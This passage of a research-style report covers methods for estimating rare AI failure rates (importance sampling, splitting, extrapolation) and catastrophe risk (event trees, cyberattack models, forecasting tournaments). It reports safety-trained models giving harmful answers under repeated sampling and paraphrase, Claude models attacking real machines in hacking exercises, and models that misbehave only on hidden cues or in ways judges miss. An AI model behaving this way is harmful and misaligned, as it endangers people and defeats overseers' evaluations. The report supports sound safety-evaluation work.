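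A shorter test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, through the rule of three. To estimate the rate itself with fewer rollouts, testers can make the failure happen more often and correct the estimate for that change, or they can approach the failure in stages.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses an altered version of the model that is likelier to fail. Testers collect its replies, pick out the failures and give each one a weight that undoes the alteration:

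estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the replies x that failed.

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model writes the reply x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. A failure that the altered model writes 10,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. On average, the estimate equals the original model's failure rate, as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

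Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, and each failure has a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take roughly ten million rollouts.

Real gains are much smaller, because the weights are never all equal. Yang and colleagues show how much this matters by splitting the error into two parts:

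squared relative error = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the altered model's failure rate, and D measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of different failures. D is zero if every failure has become more likely by the same factor, as in the example. If D were 100, the standard error in the example would be as large as the failure rate itself.

Language models make it hard to keep D small. They write a reply one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the weight of a reply is a product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 14,000 over 100 tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, a difference of 0.1% per token changes it by a factor of about 22,000. Agents and reasoning models can easily write 10,000 tokens, but most published tests use far shorter replies.

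### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need an altered model. It needs a score that measures how close a run is to failure, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on that lead up to it. The failure rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × … × P(failure, given the last level).

If a run must pass through five levels to fail, with a 10% chance of reaching each level from the one before, its chance of failing is one in 100,000. Testers start many runs, drop those that fall short of the first level, copy the ones that reach it, and vary the copies at random before trying for the next level. If the runs at every level were independent, 4,500 per level, or 22,500 in total, would give a standard error of about 10% of the estimated probability. Copies of the same few runs aren't independent, so testers need more runs in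 practice.

Splitting doesn't work when there is no way to measure how close a run is to failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. It is easy to check whether the data are gone, but there is no natural score for how close the agent came to deleting them.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to text. The method pauses at intervals and groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies replies in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the replies' weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories wrote toxic text about once in 81,000 tries. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. A version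 that grouped replies only by their toxicity so far needed more than twice as many, because the toxicity of a half-written story poorly predicts how it will end.

### Experiments on small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* with a deliberately simple problem. They estimated how often a random input would make a model with one to four layers choose a particular next token. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

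Importance sampling worked best. Wu and Hilton applied it by changing the mix of inputs, rather than the model, so that the chosen token came up more often. In their other approach, they fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extended it to the region where the model would produce the token, without searching for an input that produced it. This did worse than importance sampling but better than direct sampling.

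Wu and Hilton still want more research on the approach that came second, because importance sampling has to find failures before it can count them. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Anyone can estimate the probability of a chosen hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it. A model that misbehaves only in response to a cue that no tester can guess would pose the same problem for importance sampling.

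Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, moved from single tokens to whole passages, using methods physicists developed for rare events in molecules. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their method repeatedly rewrites part of a passage, favours text that is harder to read, and then corrects the estimate for that bias. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach.

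Many of the extreme passages contained long strings of a repeated syllable, such as the name "Trurururu" for a rhinoceros's friend, and the model assigned the repetition a fairly high probability once it had started. Direct sampling found too few extreme passages to check the lowest estimates, and some of those estimates changed by nearly 100% when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events with known probabilities, and it never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000.

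Yang and colleagues tested their own importance sampling method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately in another way. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the computation needed to make the altered model. The estimates were still rough. With 128 rollouts each on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They also gave the method a good guide to where each event could be found, and such a guide may not exist for a complicated failure.

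### Asking 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues study actual safety failures. They gave 313 openly harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse, and used an automatic judge to classify each answer as harmful or not. For each request, they compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 random answers.

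| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of this. But the right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never failed.

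Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 rollouts. At that rate, their direct check of 10,000 answers would contain only about one harmful answer, so it could confirm the smallest estimates only roughly.

The gain also varies between tasks. Liu and colleagues compared their own method with Angell and colleagues' in the toxic-story test. Judging by the spread over 40 repeated runs, Angell and colleagues' method was somewhat less precise there than direct sampling with the same budget would have been.

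Estimates that need less computation let Angell and colleagues check how much the wording of a request matters. The paraphrases in their forecasting test were not attempts to get around refusals, but they could still greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst paraphrase. The lower figure, unlike the higher one, is far too small to check directly. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how the model will answer the next user who asks for the same thing, and evaluators still have to extrapolate across inputs.

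### How to score an estimate

An estimate of one in a million is a small mistake in absolute terms when the truth is one in 10,000, but it is wrong by a factor of 100. Wu and Hilton therefore scored each estimate e of a true rate t by their ratio:

loss = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice.

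*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They used it to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a version of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal activity. When the loss penalized both kinds of error about equally, splitting performed best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation from internal activity performed best, because it tends to overestimate.

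So the best estimator may depend on its use. Someone deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer one that tends to overestimate the risk, while someone comparing two versions would want the least biased one. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their estimates are diagnostic evidence and can't certify that a model is safe. Their splitting method can reach patterns of internal activity that no real input would produce.

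The "true" rates in these tests have errors too. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four occurrences, so the "true" rate has a standard error of about 48% of its value.

### Extrapolating back from a model that fails often

Reichherzer and colleagues designed ALE for failures that safety training has made rare. The method uses a series of altered versions of a model, from ones close to the original to ones that fail often. It first measures how far each version's behaviour has moved, without judging any replies, and picks one version in which failures should be common. Testers then judge 1,024 rollouts from that version.

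Those rollouts give the altered version's failure rate. ALE also uses the token probabilities of the failures to work out how quickly the rate changes from one version to the next, then draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the original model. In one example, 124 of the 1,024 rollouts failed, a rate of 12%. If each step back towards the original divided the rate by ten, four steps would bring it to 1.2 in 100,000.

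Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, that they had trained to write more secure code. A typical failure was to compare two secret codes in a way that lets an attacker learn about them from how long the comparison takes. Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Direct counts at the lowest rates can take hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

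This is good evidence for short pieces of code from one model. ALE hasn't been tested the same way on rarer failures, because all 41 rates were high enough for direct sampling to find at least five failures. ALE also assumes a straight line, and if the line bends further down, the estimate would be wrong and nothing in the data would show it.

### Failures the altered model never shows

The most dangerous weakness of importance sampling is that it can miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each occurring in one in 200,000 rollouts, for a total rate of one in 100,000. The altered model produces the first kind in 10% of rollouts but the second in only one in a million. Of every 1,000 batches of 1,000 rollouts, about 999 will contain only the first kind and give an estimate of about half the true rate. The remaining batch will include one failure of the second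 kind, with a weight of 5, and give an estimate about 500 times too high.

The estimate is correct on average, but almost every tester will get an answer that is too low. Checking the weights won't reveal the problem, because the weights within each of the 999 misleading batches are all alike. Yang and colleagues make the same point about effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, which measures how even the observed weights are. It can be high even when the most important failures are missing from the sample.

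Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved from single expressions to whole functions, which can fail in several ways. They reweighted the same 1,024 rollouts that ALE used, then compared both estimates with direct counts. The table gives five of their 12 results. Coverage is the share of the original model's failures for which the altered model wrote the same faulty program.

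| Directly counted rate | Coverage | Reweighted estimate ÷ count | ALE estimate ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

With poor coverage, reweighting was wrong by a factor of between 11 and 77 in these cases. The estimate that was 11 times too high came from a rare failure that turned up once with an enormous weight. With good coverage, reweighting was more accurate than ALE. A tester can't tell whether coverage is good, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. Calculating both estimates makes sense, since it takes almost no extra work, and so does distrusting them if they disagree. They can still both be wrong, as in the third row.

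Changing the definition of failure can create the same gap. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the new estimate was 12 in 100,000, because those samples came from an altered model chosen to produce the old kind of failure. Their own method, which samples only from the original model, gave about 28.5. A developer that discovers a new kind of harm may therefore have to repeat its importance sampling from the beginning.

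### Errors by the judge

None of these methods can measure a failure rate much below the judge's error rate. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 100,000, a perfectly safe model will seem to fail once in 100,000 replies, and more rollouts will only make that wrong estimate more precise. For code, Reichherzer and colleagues could check for failures with a fixed program or by running tests, but judging whether advice is dangerous is much harder to automate.

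Failures that the judge misses make the estimate too low, as they do with an upper limit, and if the judge overlooks a particular kind of failure, the estimate excludes it. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't detect. People can check the flagged replies by hand, since an altered model produces only a hundred or so in 1,000 rollouts. Checking the other 900 or so for missed failures takes more work, and a single miss with a large weight could change the result.

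### Access and the danger of inducing failures

Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling requires the model's weights, and ALE requires the full token probabilities of two versions of the model. Developers and anyone studying an open model have both, but outside evaluators of a closed commercial model usually have neither. They would have to rely on the developer's estimate or negotiate deeper access.

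Dorman and colleagues' basic method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders could in principle use it through ordinary paid access. Liu and colleagues' method can also work without access to a model's internals if it groups replies by score alone, but that version did worse than direct sampling in the toxic-story test. Outsiders therefore probably can't use the most efficient of these methods.

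Making a model more likely to fail is also dangerous when the failure is severe. For a given precision, direct sampling and importance sampling produce similar numbers of failures, about 100 in the worked example. The extra danger comes from the altered model itself, which might give usable weapons instructions one time in ten instead of one time in 100,000. Anyone who stole it would not need to search for a clever prompt. An altered agent with access to real systems could also do damage during the test, and Claude models have already attacked real machines during hacking exercises.

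Reichherzer and colleagues argue that ALE adds little danger, because anyone able to run it already has the less safe of the two models it compares. That argument is fair for insecure code on an open model, but weaker for a developer whose strongest model is secret, because the altered version would be a new and more dangerous model to protect. For the worst failures, a developer could measure a harmless stand-in, such as whether the model agrees to help before it gives any details. The estimate would cover only the stand-in, so the developer would need separate evidence of how often agreement leads to real help.

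## Estimating catastrophes from scenarios and expert judgement

Testers can run a model 10,000 times to measure how often it agrees to help with a cyberattack, but they can't stage thousands of attacks on a national power grid to find out how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. For events like that, analysts either break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each one, or ask well-informed people how likely the whole event is. Nuclear engineers took the first approach in the early 1970s, before any accident at an American commercial reactor had released much radioactivity.

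### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives the example of a tree that starts with a ruptured pipe draining cooling water from a reactor. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system, such as emergency cooling, to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. If a failure requires two independent faults, analysts multiply their probabilities. If either fault is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract the probability that both occur.

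Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (years of operation of one reactor), and the core melts only if two emergency pumps both fail. Each pump fails 1% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so this sequence melts a core once in 10 million reactor-years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a fire in a shared cable room, both pumps fail about one time in 925, and the core melts about 11 times as often. The core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a melted core.

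### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to do this for real reactors. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to calculate and combine the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975), usually called WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million. It found that a core could melt in two main ways. Either the reactor loses its coolant and the emergency cooling fails, or some disturbance forces a shutdown and the systems that stop the reactor or remove its leftover heat fail. The study estimated a total of about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

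The operating record alone could not have supported that number. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melted core, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% a year, which is 300 times the study's estimate. The study's lower figure therefore depended on the trees. The executive summary nevertheless gave the probabilities an uncertainty of only a factor of five in either direction. It also gave a person a one in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors.

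Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the government asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the original study had not dealt adequately with common-cause failures.

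They also pointed out that no tree can include every way for a reactor to fail. Analysts can only try to show that the failures they left out add little to the risk, and the group was not convinced that the study had shown this for fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate far below the limit set by experience.

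Other errors made the study's risk estimates too high. It borrowed cautious assumptions from regulators and did not account for operators improvising, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the group's findings with those of the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study's results were most likely pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

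The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were neglecting the study's finding that small coolant leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. So the trees were useful for identifying the kind of accident that happened, even if the estimate of total risk was doubtful.

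American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the only core melt at a large water-cooled one was at Three Mile Island. At the study's rate, the expected number of core melts over that period would be 0.25, with about a 22% chance of at least one. One accident is therefore too few to show that the estimate was wrong.

The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at the study's rate about one core should have melted in that time. At least four have, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in 2011, not counting Chernobyl, whose design the study didn't cover. If the four meltdowns were independent, the chance of so many would be about 2%. But a single tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima, and the chance of two or more separate accidents is about 26%. The record therefore fits the study's rate much better if Fukushima counts as one accident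 rather than three. Reviewers had warned about both common causes and natural disasters 33 years before Fukushima.

### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the same approach to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the form

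expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and copying the data. The chance of success is therefore the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps succeeded, as on a path through an event tree. The models are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks for AI cyber risk too.

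The most detailed model covers small criminal groups that break into medium-sized firms, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. It assumes that 10 of these groups operate without help from AI and that each makes 200 attempts a year with about a 10% chance of success, which gives a total of about 200 successful attacks a year.

Each of these inputs depends on a series of guesses. To count the groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services. They assume that 200 of these are teams of about ten people, that 40% of the teams target firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining teams get in through software flaws. This leaves about 10 groups, with a range from one under less generous assumptions to 40 under more generous ones.

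The 200 attempts are a compromise between three estimates: 150 from a team's working hours, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep a team together. The 350 comes from treating records of roughly three to six victims a year as figures for one person, then multiplying by ten. Some of those records are for affiliates, which the model elsewhere defines as whole groups. If the records describe groups, the estimate drops to about 35. Murray and colleagues published this assumption, so readers can find and dispute it, which is an advantage over a bare probability.

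To estimate the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete a given task from two hacking benchmarks. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their disagreements, then answered again. Small improvements at each step can greatly increase an attack's overall chance of success, because the steps' probabilities multiply. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an 11% chance of success overall, and raising each step to 90% increases that to 35%.

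The human experts covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight models, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented security specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times larger.

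In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm. In the other two, it seemed to lower the expected harm, partly because Claude gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline. These ranges cut off the high end, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The models also handle very large losses poorly, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, but the experts estimated its average, and the fitted curves have an upper limit. A rare disaster affects the result only if an expert thought of it and included it in that average. The models don't account for improvements in defence, and they can't estimate the risk from an entirely new kind of attack, because they multiply a baseline that would be zero. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk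 Management* (2025) adds that attacks can cascade through connected systems, which a model of separate attacks on separate firms would leave out.

### Dark speculation

Any tree or formula leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of them. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. An agency adds up the estimates, publishes them with the stories, and starts another round.

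The precedent is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. The scenario included the weight of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods under the plume, so an insurer could look up which of its policies covered the area. The government asked only for losses, but Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, which are much harder to get from a list of policies.

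Their loss model multiplies the yearly rate of each kind of catastrophe by its average cost, then adds the results. A scenario that would happen once in 500 years and cost $50 billion contributes $100 million a year. An analyst who relies on history and only casually considers other possibilities might count a fifth of that, underestimating the risk by $80 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. If the underwriters greatly exaggerate the danger, the analyst could get closer to the truth by ignoring the scenario. The main safeguard is to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters can assign a probability close to zero however alarming the writers make the scenario. This works only if the underwriters are good at spotting implausible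 scenarios, and there may never be an event to check their estimates against.

A radioactive bomb at a particular corner on a particular morning is far less likely than one somewhere in the country, so the underwriters also have to decide how many similar attacks each scenario represents. If two scenarios represent overlapping sets of attacks, adding their losses counts some of the harm twice.

The mathematics also assumes that the average loss is finite, and some of the results need a finite variance too. Neither assumption is safe if AI losses have tails like those of wars, pandemics and data breaches. Carpenter and colleagues offer no estimates of losses from AI, so their proposal remains untested for AI. Its most dependable benefit may be that a story with a clear sequence of steps helps people see where they could interrupt it, for example by watching for unusual orders of laboratory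 supplies. Published stories could also give ideas to attackers, or show a misaligned AI which plans people are prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of them private.

### A small error in the tail

Suppose analysts have settled on a scenario with ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success. That gives 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years on average. Each success costs at least $100 million, and the losses follow a Pareto law. The average loss is α/(α−1) times the minimum, so

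expected yearly loss = 10 × 0.02 × $100 million × α/(α−1).

At a tail index of 1.1, the average loss per success is $1.1 billion and the expected yearly loss is $220 million. Lowering the index to 1.05, a change of less than 5%, almost doubles both, to $2.1 billion and $420 million.

We can't tell from data which tail index is right. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1.05 by two standard errors with the Hill estimator requires data on about 1,900 successful attacks. At one attack every five years, collecting that much data would take nearly 10,000 years.

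Most of the difference comes from attacks that cost more than $1 trillion, which would happen only once in about 80,000 to 125,000 years and may not be possible. If no attack can cost more than that, the expected yearly loss is about $140 million at the higher index and $168 million at the lower one, so the gap shrinks from $200 million to about $27 million. It may therefore be more useful to ask what would stop an attack from growing that large than to refine the index. These estimates also assume that losses follow a Pareto distribution, and errors in the choice of model can be bigger than errors in any of its inputs.

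### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a whole catastrophe directly, without estimating each step. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier short-term questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams.

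The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions that far ahead they rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say. Those incentives encourage people to understand the other side, but they don't reward accurate forecasts of the events themselves.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The table gives the median forecasts. In the AI rows, the experts are AI specialists.

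| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The specialists may have chosen to work on AI risk because they already found it alarming. But the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next year or so, which is little evidence that they can predict a new technology over eight decades.

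Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI specialists' was 2030. It happened in July 2025. A 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, looked at four questions about AI benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to what happened, and the specialists about 25%.

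This counts against any low estimate of risk that depended on slow progress. It doesn't confirm the specialists' 3%, because a forecaster who correctly predicts how capable AI becomes can still be wrong about whether it kills anyone. Across all the questions with known answers, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The follow-up also found no clear relationship between a person's accuracy on those questions and the probability they gave for extinction.

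A much larger survey shows how much such estimates can depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Planners therefore have reason not to treat either figure as a measurement of the risk.

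### Do forecasts of thresholds measure danger?

Taleb objects to using forecasting tournaments to assess tail risks, even when the forecasters are accurate. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that people can learn to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a quantity will cross a threshold, but that the harm beyond the threshold can vary without limit. They call this use of tournaments a "masquerade" and recommend extreme value theory instead.

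Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the argument in a formula. For a threshold K, where P(x) is the chance of exceeding x,

expected harm from events above K = K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K to infinity.

The first term is the harm if every event stopped at the threshold. The second is the extra harm from events that go further. In the cyberattack example, with yearly rates in place of probabilities, the first term is $20 million a year whichever index is right. The second is $200 million at an index of 1.1 and $400 million at 1.05. Even a forecaster who knew the exact rate of successful attacks would not know which index applies.

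Someone who tracks only the forecast probability of a loss could think the danger has fallen when the expected loss has risen. For example, if a hazard changes from a 2% chance of losing $1 billion to a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, the probability halves but the expected loss rises fivefold, from $20 million to $100 million.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, and his co-authors Lu and Mellers answered the 2020 paper in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022). They say the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, never to map the tails of distributions. This required questions with answers that would soon be known. They consider the two programmes complementary. Superforecasters try to catch real events with few false alarms, while Taleb accepts more false alarms in order to alert people to systemic dangers.

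They also ask how Taleb can justify extreme precautions against some dangers and not others without at least tacitly judging how likely each one is. This is a strong objection. Taleb and colleagues restrict such precautions to dangers that multiply and threaten whole systems, but many imaginable dangers fit that description, and nobody can take every precaution against all of them.

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues reject the view that the approaches are complementary and dispute what Taleb and Tetlock meant in their joint 2013 paper. They argue that the language of false alarms suits medical tests but not insurance, where the size of the loss matters. They also add a proof about converting probabilities into losses. Under a Pareto law, the loss that has a chance p of being exceeded is proportional to p^(−1/α), so halving p multiplies that loss by about 1.9 when α is 1.1 and by about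 3 when α is 0.62, the value fitted to pandemics. If a forecaster's uncertainty about p follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the average of the corresponding losses is infinite unless α is greater than 1/a.

A forecaster who knows almost nothing, and so considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, has an a of 1, which makes the average infinite for pandemics. With an a of 10, which gives very little weight to probabilities near zero, the average is finite for any index above 0.1. The proof is therefore a good reason to distrust a vague forecast of a fat-tailed hazard, but a weaker reason to distrust a well-informed one.

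Some of the exchange was less useful because it didn't address whether a threshold forecast measures expected harm. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers challenged Taleb to be open about the returns of the investment strategies based on these ideas, and Taleb and colleagues asked why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good.

Taleb is right that skill at estimating P(K), the probability that harm exceeds a threshold K, gives no information about how far events go beyond K. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers are right that the forecast is still useful. Under a Pareto law with tail exponent α > 1, the expected harm from events above K is P(K) × K × α/(α−1). Someone therefore has to estimate P(K), and any error in it changes the expected harm by the same proportion.

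Forecasters could also help with the tail if organisers asked them about several thresholds. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining a forecast of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. In the cyberattack example, a similar proportional change does matter. Lowering the tail index from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the yearly rate of losses above $1 billion from 1.59% to 1.78% and nearly doubles the expected loss. But a forecaster would need to reliably distinguish those rates for an event that happens about once in 60 years, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that they don't know how much their methods improve judgements of events that rare.

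## Allowing for errors in the estimate itself

Every estimate of a rare failure depends on assumptions that could be wrong, such as independent trials, a straight tail or a complete event tree. A small chance of a mistake hardly matters when the estimated risk is 10%, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the chance of a mistake is usually far larger than the estimate itself, and most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

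### The flawed-argument formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is

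0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed. Lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than stated, but a figure of one in a billion is already so close to zero that it can barely fall. For larger figures the correction is trivial. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI, for example, would barely change. The formula matters for AI mainly when someone claims that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

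The argument by Ord and colleagues for allowing for errors could also be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was, and that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the adjusted estimate would still be about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Before the RHIC collider started in 2000, physicists considered whether it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years. One group of physicists wrote that the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error", even on cautious assumptions. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that their margin allowed about a one in 10,000 chance that the collider would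 destroy the Earth.

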